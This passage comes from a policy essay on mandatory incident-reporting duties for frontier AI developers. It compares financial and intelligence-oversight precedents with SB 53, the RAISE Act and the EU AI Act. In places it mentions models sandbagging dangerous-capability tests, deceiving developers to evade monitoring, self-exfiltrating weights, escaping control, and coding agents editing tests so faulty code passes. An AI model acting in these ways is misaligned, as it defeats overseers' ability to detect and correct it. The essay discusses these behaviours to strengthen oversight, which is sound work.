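Congress funds the intelligence agencies and can withhold money, as it did in October 1984 when it suspended funding for the Nicaraguan rebels. Section 3094 also bars agencies from spending money on a covert action without a presidential finding. Sections 3091 to 3093 set no fines for officials who fail to inform the committees, perhaps because Congress can punish an agency through its funding. An AI regulator usually doesn't fund the companies it oversees, so a law that copied only the duty to inform would have little force. It would also need substantial fines or a power to restrict what a developer does with its models. The government might have some additional influence over developers that depend on its contracts.

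Intelligence agencies also have no shareholders or commercial competitors. A developer may worry that a leaked report will reveal its next model to a rival, or that investors will use the report against it in court. It therefore has commercial reasons for withholding information, which an agency lacks, and a stronger claim to confidential treatment. The difference is one of degree, because Casey and the officials who hid the 2001 programme had strong motives for silence even though they had no profits to protect.

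In one respect, a legislature can demand more from a company than from an agency. Presidents have argued that the Constitution sometimes allows them to withhold advance notice from Congress. The 1980 law avoided settling the question by requiring agencies to inform the committees only as far as was consistent with each branch's constitutional powers. An AI developer can't make that argument because it isn't a branch of government. A legislature could therefore leave out the exception for extremely sensitive matters and require the developer to give everything to the cleared specialists, although the company would normally keep legal protections such as confidentiality with its lawyers.

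## Financial supervision as a model

Banks and insurers have shareholders, rivals and trade secrets, as AI developers do, but their regulators still expect them to report bad news early. British regulators impose a residual duty on every firm they authorise to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told, even when no specific rule requires it. American bank regulators rely more on examiners who can inspect a bank's records directly. Governments also require banks to report customers they suspect of money laundering, even without proof.

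### The British residual duty

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how British financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. Its Principle 11 requires a firm to be open and cooperative with its regulators and to disclose "anything relating to the firm of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound, uses almost the same words in Rule 7 of its *Fundamental Rules*.

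Both rules depend on what the regulator would reasonably expect, so unlike the US nuclear duty to volunteer information, they can apply even when a firm hasn't recognised that something is significant. Neither rule sets a deadline or lists what firms must disclose.

Firms also file regular returns and specific notices, as the FCA explains elsewhere in its handbook, so Principle 11 mainly matters for whatever those miss. Compliance staff get more help from the FCA's *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements*, which combines binding rules with guidance on the principle. The main entries are:

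| What the firm should report | When | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that could seriously harm its customers, its reputation or the financial system | Immediately, once it has information suggesting that this has happened or may happen | Rule |
| A significant breach of the FCA's rules | Immediately, on the same basis | Rule |
| An investigation of the firm by another regulator | Immediately | Rule |
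| Significant suspected dishonesty by an employee in regulated work | Immediately | Rule |
| A new type of product, a major outsourcing contract or a large expansion | Early, before making any commitment | Guidance |
| A significant failure in its own systems or controls | Depends on the event | Guidance |

The firm has to consider both how likely a future event is and how bad it would be. It may therefore have to report an unlikely catastrophe but not an equally unlikely minor problem. This approach suits frontier AI, where the worst outcomes may also be unlikely.

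The guidance on Principle 11 says that compliance "includes, but is not limited to" its examples, so the FCA can add detail without narrowing the duty. In June 2026 it added numerical thresholds for compensation cases. A firm should now tell the FCA if, for instance, a problem with one product may cost it £10 million or more, or half that product's annual revenue. GRIP's *FCA updates guidance on when to make a notification* describes the change as expanding the circumstances in which firms need to consider notifying the regulator. An AI regulator could likewise start with a general duty and add thresholds as it learns which reports are useful.

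Principle 11 also covers a firm's unregulated activities and takes account of other companies in its group. A similar duty for AI would cover a model that never leaves the company, or a test run by an overseas subsidiary. The firm can give notice by telephone, but it has to make sure the regulator understands the message. Cruise played a video over a bad connection and didn't mention the dragging, so it would have struggled to meet that standard.

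### Goldman Sachs and the American investigation

Until 2013, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) did the work of both the FCA and the PRA. One of its best-known Principle 11 cases concerned Fabrice Tourre, a Goldman Sachs banker.

In New York, Tourre helped put together Abacus, a complex investment linked to American mortgages. He then moved to Goldman Sachs International in London and obtained the FSA's approval to deal with customers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating Abacus, and on 29 September 2009 its staff sent Tourre a Wells Notice, a formal warning that they planned to recommend legal action against him. Several senior managers in London knew about the notice, but the FSA didn't find out until the SEC sued on 16 April 2010. Tourre kept his approval in the meantime.

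The FSA accepted in its *Final Notice* (2010) that nobody had hidden the warning on purpose. The lawyers in New York saw the matter as an American regulator's inquiry into an American product. The managers in London assumed the lawyers would tell whoever needed to know. But no one told the London compliance department, which was responsible for deciding what to tell the FSA. The company also had a global database of its employees' registrations, and the FSA thought the team running it would probably have spotted Tourre's British approval if anyone had told them about the Wells Notice.

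The FSA fined the firm £17.5 million, reduced from £25 million because the firm settled early. The fine covered both the failure to disclose and the lack of systems for passing on information. The FSA noted in the firm's favour that it had a good record and that no customers were harmed. It still considered the breach serious, because the managers were experienced and the warning was obviously relevant to Tourre's approval.

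A more precise rule wouldn't have helped. American brokers already had one, requiring them to update an employee's record within 30 days of learning about a Wells Notice. According to FINRA's *Goldman Sachs to Pay $650,000 for Failing to Disclose Wells Notices*, Goldman's New York company took more than seven months to do so for Tourre. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, fined it for that lapse and a similar one involving another employee. The same group had broken a vague rule in one country and a precise one in the other. Both times, as at North Anna, the information never reached the people who could have reported it.

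### Prudential and the strategy meeting

Prudential, one of Britain's largest insurers, considered its obligations and decided that it didn't yet have to tell the FSA about a planned acquisition, so it didn't. In early 2010 it was negotiating to buy AIA, an Asian insurer owned by the American group AIG, for $35.5 billion. It planned to raise £14.5 billion from shareholders, which would have been the largest issue of its kind in the UK. The FSA supervised Prudential and would have had to scrutinise the deal.

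The directors worried about a leak, and at a meeting on 31 January they listed the FSA among its possible sources. The next day Credit Suisse, which was advising on the deal, told them to approach the regulator by 3 February. The date then slipped repeatedly. By the morning of 26 February, Prudential planned to approach the FSA on 1 March, the day it expected to sign.

On 12 February, the chief executive, Tidjane Thiam, and another director attended an annual meeting at which the FSA reviewed the group's strategy. Officials asked detailed questions about growth in Asia and plans to raise capital. The directors talked about Asia at length but didn't mention AIA, even though Prudential sent AIG a revised offer with a specific price that same day. The FSA learned of the deal on 27 February, after the media reported it. Prudential abandoned the purchase in June when AIG refused to lower the price.

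In its *Final Notice* (2013), the FSA fined Prudential's main UK insurance company £16 million. Fines across the group totalled £30 million, and the FSA publicly censured Thiam.

The insurance company had argued that the duty was too vague to justify punishing a breach. It said that a firm must be able to predict whether its conduct will break a rule, so the FSA should interpret such a broad rule narrowly. FSA guidance on changes of ownership called for a discussion before a formal agreement, and nobody had signed an agreement. The company also said that the deal was only a possibility in mid-February and that the regulator could do nothing useful until the deal became likely.

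The FSA replied that its guidance gave examples and did not set the limits of the duty. The likelihood of the deal mattered, but so did its size and its possible effect on the financial system. A firm can't know how long officials will need to examine a matter or what else they will ask for, so they need to hear about it early. In this case, officials had to make complicated decisions in a hurry and were poorly prepared for questions from regulators abroad.

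The FSA did accept that it would not punish conduct its own guidance had suggested was acceptable, and that a firm is liable only if it should reasonably have realised that it had to disclose.

### Is the duty too vague to punish?

Prudential disputed when it had to tell the FSA about a purchase of that size, not whether the FSA would want to know. Vagueness is a bigger problem for timing than for subject matter, and the company had a respectable argument on timing, because no rule specified whether it should speak on 3 February or 17 February. That argument doesn't excuse its answers at the meeting on 12 February, when officials asked about expansion in Asia and raising capital and the company left out its largest plan for either.

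The size of the fine is harder to defend. The FSA accepted that the company had acted neither deliberately nor recklessly and that there were no comparable earlier decisions. Milbank's *FSA Fines Prudential and Publicly Censures its CEO* (2013) noted that previous Principle 11 cases had mostly involved small brokers and advisers who filed incorrect reports. Prudential's insurance company could afford the £16 million, about 1.5% of its 2010 profit, but the FSA still fined it for an honest misjudgement of how the standard applied to a new kind of case. No court examined the FSA's reasoning, because the company withdrew its appeal.

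Judges have since enforced similar wording against an individual. In *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), the former head of Barclays challenged a penalty over a letter that misdescribed his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. The Upper Tribunal agreed that he had failed to disclose information of which the regulators would reasonably expect notice, and imposed a fine of £1.1 million, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The phrase is evidently precise enough for a court to apply. However, Staley had recklessly approved an inaccurate letter, so his case is weak evidence of how the duty applies to a firm that stays silent when nobody has asked.

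A pending case also involves a regulator's question. In 2026 the FCA decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of the firm BancTrust, £99,600 for failing to disclose three matters. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* explains that the FCA read in a Spanish-language article that an authority had frozen his accounts, and asked BancTrust about the article. BancTrust's reply, to which Fuenmayor contributed, did not mention the freeze. He has appealed, so the findings are provisional.

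Most enforcement is more routine. National Law Review's *Openness and co-operation* counted 27 companies and individuals penalised in one October for breaching rules that included Principle 11, and most of the companies' lapses were minor and administrative. Lawyers who advise firms still complain about the duty. Mills & Reeve's *Self-reporting obligations for regulated financial services firms* calls it a potential "minefield", because a firm may alarm its regulator unnecessarily or face sanctions for staying quiet.

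The objection is a good reason to treat honest mistakes about timing more leniently, particularly while the duty is new, but on this record it isn't a reason to give up the duty. In the prominent cases, the firm or executive knew a fact of obvious importance, and several had also answered a question badly. A new AI regulator will have no past cases to guide developers, so it should publish examples before it fines anyone heavily for a misjudgment.

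The duty is also weak against a firm that is prepared to lie. The Bank of London, a new bank, had to show £38 million of capital before it could operate without restrictions. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2026), the bank falsely claimed to have the money. A senior manager falsified documents, including an account statement showing that an investor had paid £10 million into the parent company. Mishcon de Reya's *PRA fines the Bank of London for failing to act with integrity* adds that the bank's leaders didn't tell regulators about crisis talks in 2024 to prepare for insolvency. The PRA set the penalty at £12 million but reduced it to £2 million because the bank and its parent couldn't afford more.

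### Examiners who read the books

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can send people into a firm's premises during business hours without warning, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on what the firm tells it. This kind of access is central to American bank regulation.

A law dating from the Civil War lets federal examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs" of a national bank and question its staff under oath. Other statutes give similar powers over other banks. Most banks get a full examination at least once a year, or every 18 months if they are small and healthy. The largest have teams of examiners assigned to them permanently. Examiners read loan files, internal audits and board papers. They can also inspect work that a contractor does for the bank, whereas Article 91 gives the European Commission no such power over an AI developer's contractors.

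A bank examiner can ask for records without already knowing of a problem. She can choose 200 loans at random, read the files, and find bad lending that nobody had mentioned. She can also ask for the internal auditors' last ten reports and learn what worried the bank's own staff. The bank therefore has less control over what the regulator sees, although it still decides what its staff write down.

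Banks must nevertheless volunteer news that can't wait for the next examination. Since 2022, a bank has had to notify its main federal regulator of a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours. The rule covers incidents that have materially disrupted, or are reasonably likely to materially disrupt, the bank's services or an important line of business, and incidents that threaten the country's financial stability. An email or phone call is enough. When they adopted the rule, the regulators expected only about 150 notices a year.

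The 36 hours start when the bank determines that the incident is serious enough to report, which may be well after it discovers the intrusion. If staff find an intruder at noon on Monday but don't establish until 6 p.m. on Tuesday that payments are likely to fail, the notice is due at 6 a.m. on Thursday. The rule requires no notice if they conclude that the intruder did no damage, so it doesn't cover most near misses. Bank examiners can still find those in the bank's logs, but an AI regulator that copied the 36-hour rule without the examiners would miss them.

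Access doesn't ensure that a regulator will act. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published that April, found that in 2021 examiners had criticised how the bank managed the risk of running out of cash, and in 2022 how its board and managers oversaw risk. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In August 2022, Federal Reserve staff began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action in which the bank would have committed to fixing some of these problems, but they hadn't finished it when the bank collapsed.

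The review concluded that supervisors had underestimated some of the dangers and had been too slow to force the bank to deal with those they recognised. It attributed this partly to a policy shift that made staff gather more evidence before acting. Randal Quarles, who was in charge of supervision at the time, rejected this explanation. Either way, more disclosure would have done little, because the bank's weaknesses were already in the examiners' files. Whoever sets up an AI regulator should decide in advance what will happen, and how soon, if a developer leaves a finding unresolved.

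### Reporting a suspicion

Money-laundering laws deal with a different gap in knowledge. A bank may see that a customer's payments look odd but be unable to prove a crime, and waiting for proof would make its report useless. American banks must therefore file a suspicious activity report when they know, suspect, or have reason to suspect that a transaction, generally of at least $5,000, involves criminal money or has no apparent lawful purpose. Because having reason to suspect is enough, a bank can't excuse a missing report by saying that its staff ignored obvious signs.

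The bank has 30 days to file the report after it first detects the facts, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It must phone the authorities at once about anything urgent, such as ongoing laundering. It may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for making one.

The reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which received about 4.7 million in the 2024 fiscal year, or nearly 13,000 a day. FinCEN has only a few hundred staff, so it puts the reports in a database that investigators elsewhere can search.

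No one has a reliable figure for how many of the reports are useful. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that they had filed more than 640,000 reports in 2017. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. That understates the reports' use, because an investigator can read one in the database without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed investigators instead, and estimated in a 2020 report that 72% of staff at six federal agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But an investigator who used one report in those four years would count towards that figure, and the survey also covered other kinds of bank report.

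The two surveys are compatible. Most suspicious activity reports probably lead to nothing, but the database as a whole helps many investigations. This is acceptable for a financial crime database, which becomes more useful as it grows, but it would be worse for an AI regulator that needs someone to read each report within a week.

The volume of reports is a smaller danger in AI because there are so few developers. If ten of them each reported one suspicion a day, the regulator would receive 3,650 reports a year. American financial institutions file that many in about seven hours. The regulator would struggle instead to find staff who can judge whether a suspicion about a model is well founded.

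The suspicion trigger is worth copying. Suppose a model fails a hacking test that its predecessor passed, and the engineers suspect that it is hiding its abilities by failing on purpose. They may need months to prove this, or may never be able to. A duty triggered by reasonable suspicion would inform the regulator at the start of that period, rather than only after a dangerous capability is confirmed.

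Developers would have to monitor their models closely enough to form suspicions. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to crimes that included failing to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Its automatic monitoring had left out 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18 trillion, over more than six years. A bank can't report transactions it has chosen not to monitor, so the law punishes inadequate monitoring as well as failure to report.

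In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators confirmed that a bank needn't write down why it decided against filing a suspicious activity report, which saves banks a good deal of paperwork. But an AI regulator, which would oversee fewer firms and have less experience, should want developers to keep such records, because they would show how each developer decides what to report.

### What carries over to AI

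Principle 11 applies to a firm rather than to any of its products, and this approach would be useful in AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that legislators should regulate large developers as companies, as they often do in finance and insurance. Many proposed laws would instead apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan's counterexample to this approach is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below California's proposed limit. They also point out that some risks, such as an insider sabotaging a safety system, don't come from a model's properties.

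They don't recommend any particular disclosure rule, but their argument fits a residual duty well. Under a duty to report anything relating to the firm that the regulator would expect to hear about, nobody has to first decide whether a model crosses a threshold.

The small number of developers also makes close supervision affordable. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier companies in the United States. Assigning ten examiners to each would take at most 100 people, far fewer than work in bank supervision, though AI specialists are expensive to hire. Several proposals for AI examiners exist.

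Financial regulators have other advantages that an AI regulator would lack, the most important being the power to grant and withdraw licences. A bank that loses its authorisation must close, and the Bank of London needed the PRA's permission before it could operate fully. The FSA could also have withdrawn its approval of Tourre. Few AI regulators have a comparable power. The European Commission comes closest, since it can require a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market, but American states can mostly only seek fines.

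Financial supervisors also have many similar firms to compare. The Federal Reserve could tell that 31 open findings was a lot because it supervised other banks of the same size. An official overseeing five AI developers, each using its own tests, can't easily tell whether twelve escaped agents in a year is a bad result or a sign of good monitoring.

Long experience has also given banking shared measurements. Banks and their supervisors can measure a shortage of capital in pounds or dollars, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous an AI model is, so numerical thresholds like the FCA's are harder to write for AI. Staffing is another difference. The FCA employs around 5,000 people to oversee roughly 40,000 firms, and it has enough staff to read notices that turn out to be trivial.

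These gaps affect the three designs unequally. A residual duty needs little more than published examples and a few competent readers, so a new regulator could start with that design. Examiners need legal access and technical skill, and their findings achieve little unless the regulator can force a company to act on them. Suspicion reports need developers to monitor their own systems well, which a law would probably have to require.

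### New York's choice of regulator

New York has already assigned oversight of frontier AI to a financial regulator. Amendments to the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, created an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The department supervises about 3,000 banks, insurers and other firms. It has also licensed cryptocurrency businesses since 2015, so it has experience of regulating technology that changes quickly.

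The Act follows financial practice in two ways. Large developers must register and keep their details up to date, and they pay a charge that funds the office overseeing them, much as banks and insurers fund the rest of the department.

The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, the same time the department's cybersecurity regulation gives financial firms to report an incident. The deadline is probably not a third borrowing from financial supervision, because it was already in the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, when the reports were to go to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

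The office lacks the department's stronger tools. The department's banking staff can examine a bank's records, but Kwon and Casper read the Act as giving officials no specific power to demand information from AI developers. The office also can't refuse to register a company because its models seem unsafe. The Act has no general disclosure duty like Principle 11, so a developer that discovers something alarming outside the definition of a critical safety incident may not have to disclose it until the next quarterly summary, or at all.

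Two parts of the department's cybersecurity regulation would be easy to adapt. One requires a firm that has reported an incident to keep updating the department as it learns more. The other requires the firm's chief executive and head of security to sign a statement every year, either certifying that the firm complied or admitting where it did not. The office can issue regulations under the RAISE Act, and could perhaps use them to introduce versions of both. It would almost certainly have to go back to the legislature for powers to examine developers or suspend their work.

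## Writing a disclosure duty for frontier AI

New York's legislature would have to reopen the RAISE Act to add such powers, and California's governor has already ordered officials to recommend changes to SB 53. Both states may therefore soon redraft their reporting duties. Anyone drafting such a duty has to decide who must report, what triggers a report, how soon it is due, what it must contain, and what developers must send on a schedule even when nothing has gone wrong.

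The table compares SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) with the final RAISE Act (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The EU column combines the binding Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act with the voluntary Code of Practice.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
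| Who must report | Developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious incidents; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
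| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same | No separate rule |
| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
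| Later reports | Optional | Optional, but the regulator can add requirements | Under the Code, every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| Due on a schedule | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | The same, plus registration every two years | Under the Code, a report on each model at release, with updates after material changes and normally every six months for the most capable models |
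| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Who has to report

Both state laws identify frontier developers by the computing power used to train a model, including later fine-tuning. Only developers whose group revenue exceeds $500 million have to publish safety frameworks or send quarterly summaries. Frontier developers with less revenue, including well-funded start-ups, still have to report critical safety incidents, but both statutes set fines for failing to report only for the large developers.

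The incident also has to involve a frontier model. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models. In *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* (2026), the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, predicts that more efficient training will soon make this limit outdated by producing models that are more capable than today's best but trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. LawAI would keep the threshold for deciding which companies the law covers, but require those companies to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, "whether released, internal, or still in training".

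That is a sensible fix, and it fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating companies rather than models. It still wouldn't cover a company that built something dangerous without exceeding the threshold. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the thresholds every year, starting by January 2027. The statute doesn't require the department to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which causes most of the problems.

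The EU's presumption starts at a tenth of the American figure, and the Commission can designate other models. But the AI Act essentially applies to models that a provider has placed on the EU market. It is less certain whether the Act covers a model that is still in development or that only employees use, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). Some scholars argue that a model headed for the EU market must comply from the start of development, with enforcement waiting until launch, but that argument doesn't cover a model that the company never plans to sell.

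Bastians and Herbosch think that a developer may have to report an unreleased model's role in an incident if a released model was also involved, even indirectly. If agents running on a released model and an unreleased one together broke into a hospital's network, the developer would have to report both models' roles. If the unreleased model acted alone, the developer could argue that it did not have to report anything to the Commission. Bastians and Herbosch would extend the duty to internal models with a foreseeable and substantial impact in the EU, but they doubt that the Act's text supports this.

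The state laws largely avoid the problem because they don't depend on a sale. New York's law covers a model "operating" in the state, which should include one that only a developer's own staff use in a Manhattan office.

### What starts the duty

California and New York define a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
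2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

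Under these definitions, a foreign government could steal a model's weights and the developer might have nothing to report until harm resulted. LawAI describes three of the four categories as requiring physical harm. That is slightly too strong, because a catastrophic risk can involve property damage alone, and both statutes count intangible property. But on LawAI's reading the damage must exceed $1 billion, and in all three categories the harm must occur before the developer has to report. Deception is the only category that can cover a near miss, but the developer must judge whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and honest engineers could disagree about that.

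Both legislatures considered broader triggers. In California, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an Assembly committee analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that when the San Francisco Public Press asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, about the late amendments, his staff replied that they were unable to say who had made individual edits or why. In New York, the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm. These included unauthorised access to the weights and a model acting without a user's request, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amendment signed in March 2026 replaced these with California's four categories.

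The EU's definition has a different defect. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

As Bastians and Herbosch explain, legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning products set up for particular uses, such as a tool that screens job applicants. They added rules for the underlying general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, but never adapted the definition. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so an attack that only damages or steals data may not qualify. The word "irreversible" is also a problem. If a model shut down a water utility for three days before engineers restored the supply, a developer could argue that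 the disruption was reversible.

The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. Their examples are cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model's weights leave a secure environment, possibly because the model itself copied them. The Code of Practice uses similar wording. Bastians and Herbosch infer from "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target, and they support the Commission's reading because the duty is meant to inform regulators about systemic risks. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court or settles how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

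One proposal is for the AI Office to amend the guidelines so that they clearly cover attacks by models and near misses that reveal a material increase in systemic risk. The duty would also cover increases in other dangers, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons. The Commission can amend guidelines faster than the EU can amend a law, but a developer facing a fine can argue that the Commission has rewritten the Act instead of interpreting it.

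None of the three regimes would require a developer to report the water-utility test as an incident. The test injured nobody, and the model attacked only what the testers told it to attack. Officials might learn about it from a scheduled report.

LawAI would replace the judgement about catastrophic risk with a list of events that an engineer can observe. Even if no harm followed, developers would have to report unauthorised access to unreleased weights, unauthorised changes or copying, models that evade their developer's controls or launch cyberattacks by themselves, and any damage or disruption to critical infrastructure. They would also have to report deaths, serious injuries and substantial property damage to which a model materially contributed in the areas the law treats as catastrophic risks, without the 50-person minimum.

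The proposal is much better than the current definition, but the trigger for getting around controls is too broad. Coding agents sometimes get around small restrictions, for instance by editing a test so that faulty code passes. A developer that reported every case could overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports. The trigger should cover only controls that exist to contain or monitor the model.

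GovAI would explicitly include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, but the federal AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing. GovAI has the better argument, since the year's best-known breakouts happened during tests. SB 53's exception for deception is narrow enough to keep. It excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, so developers must still report a model that deceives them during a test of something else.

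No list will be complete, so LawAI adds two safeguards. One would let California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, add categories by regulation. New York's office may already have much of this power, because the RAISE Act lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office could try to use this provision to require reports of near misses, although a developer might object that a regulation can't override the statute's definition of an incident.

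The other safeguard is a residual duty to report near misses and any other incident that, in the developer's own opinion, bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. Like the US nuclear rule, this excuses a developer that fails to recognise an obviously important incident. Worse, it gives managers a reason to avoid forming an opinion, or at least writing one down. Britain's financial regulators avoid this by requiring firms to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. A drafter can combine the two tests by requiring developers to disclose both what they believe is important and what no reasonable developer could dismiss as unimportant.

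### Deadlines and contents

New York's deadline is stricter than California's partly because it is clearer about when the period starts. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident, but is unclear about whether that means when an engineer sees the evidence or when the lawyers decide that the event meets the definition.

Suppose an engineer finds convincing evidence at 9 a.m. on Monday that a model has been deceiving its monitors in a dangerous way, and the developer's lawyers classify the deception as a critical safety incident on Friday. In New York the report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday, because by Monday the developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. In California the developer could argue that its 15 days to report started on Friday.

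Both states also require developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That authority might be a police force that knows nothing about AI. In New York, this warning doesn't replace the 72-hour report, according to the regulator's website as described in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The statute should include this rule, because its main deadline is "subject to" the emergency rule, which a developer could read as a choice between the warning and the report.

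The EU Code of Practice gives developers that sign it two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The deadline is shorter for a breach than for a death, presumably because officials may still be able to stop the breach from spreading. A new law could also set deadlines by type of harm, but it would need to apply to every developer, because those that haven't signed the Code only have to report without undue delay.

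A fast report can contain very little information. In California and New York, a developer could write: "On 3 May, a model we use internally deceived our monitoring system in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. We have corrected the problem." That gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and the fact of internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't authorise Cal OES to demand a follow-up.

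The usual solution is to ask for a brief notice first and a full account later. The Code does this, and its reports cover the chain of events, the models involved, the harm and the developer's response. GovAI suggests some further requirements:

- The law should specify which data developers must preserve. An official can't reconstruct what an agent did after the company has deleted its logs, and LawAI would require developers to keep the evidence for five years.
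- It should be easier to trace an agent's actions to their source. A victim may see only an unfamiliar program on its network and have no idea which developer to call.
- Developers should have to plan how they will fix a failure, and somebody should check that they carry out the plan.

GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious cases.

### Reports due on a schedule

Regulators can't learn about a danger that is still growing from an incident report, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to send them summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. This duty is narrower than the word "any" suggests, because a developer that assesses less has less to summarise, as LawAI points out.

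The statutes limit this problem slightly. Each large developer must describe in its published framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and must follow that framework. A developer that has promised a monthly assessment breaks the law if it skips one. But developers write their own frameworks, so they can make vague promises. They can also weaken an existing promise if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

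Quarterly summaries are slow as well. Under guidance from New York's Department of Financial Services, they are due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If a developer assesses a dangerous finding on 2 January 2027, the summary might not arrive until 30 April, 118 days later. A developer can use another reasonable schedule in New York only if the office agrees, but in California it only has to notify Cal OES in writing.

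LawAI would replace the summaries with a quarterly report on every category of catastrophic risk and on AI systems that automate AI research. The report would cover internal models and those that only selected outsiders can use. Developers would have to state whether any model had reached, or was likely to reach, a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. They would also have to tell the state within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the level last reported. These changes would fix both the delay and the dependence on the developer's choice of assessments. They would work best if the first report gave measurable levels, since otherwise no one could tell whether a risk had risen substantially.

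*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for what to report. It defines internal deployment by whether a model performs privileged tasks, such as writing training code, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core systems. Earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Stix and colleagues, limited the term to models that only the developer can use. A model on public sale can also do all of these tasks inside the company that built it, often with more access than any customer gets, and a law that covered only unreleased models would miss that use.

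Their list covers capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. These fields would be the most useful to a regulator:

- how each internal model relates to the developer's public models, and where its abilities differ sharply, for example in hacking;
- what share of the computing power spent on running models inside the company goes to models doing privileged tasks;
- which tasks the models perform, and whether they usually run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human direction;
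- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how;
- which safeguards and monitors are in place, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool them;
- how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour;
- which uses the company prohibits, and roughly how many employees have access.

Several of these questions can be answered with a number, so a change from one report to the next is easier to see. Suppose a developer reports that experts reviewed 85% of changes to its training process in one quarter and 60% in the next. Nothing has gone wrong, and no incident rule would apply, but an official would know to ask why the share fell.

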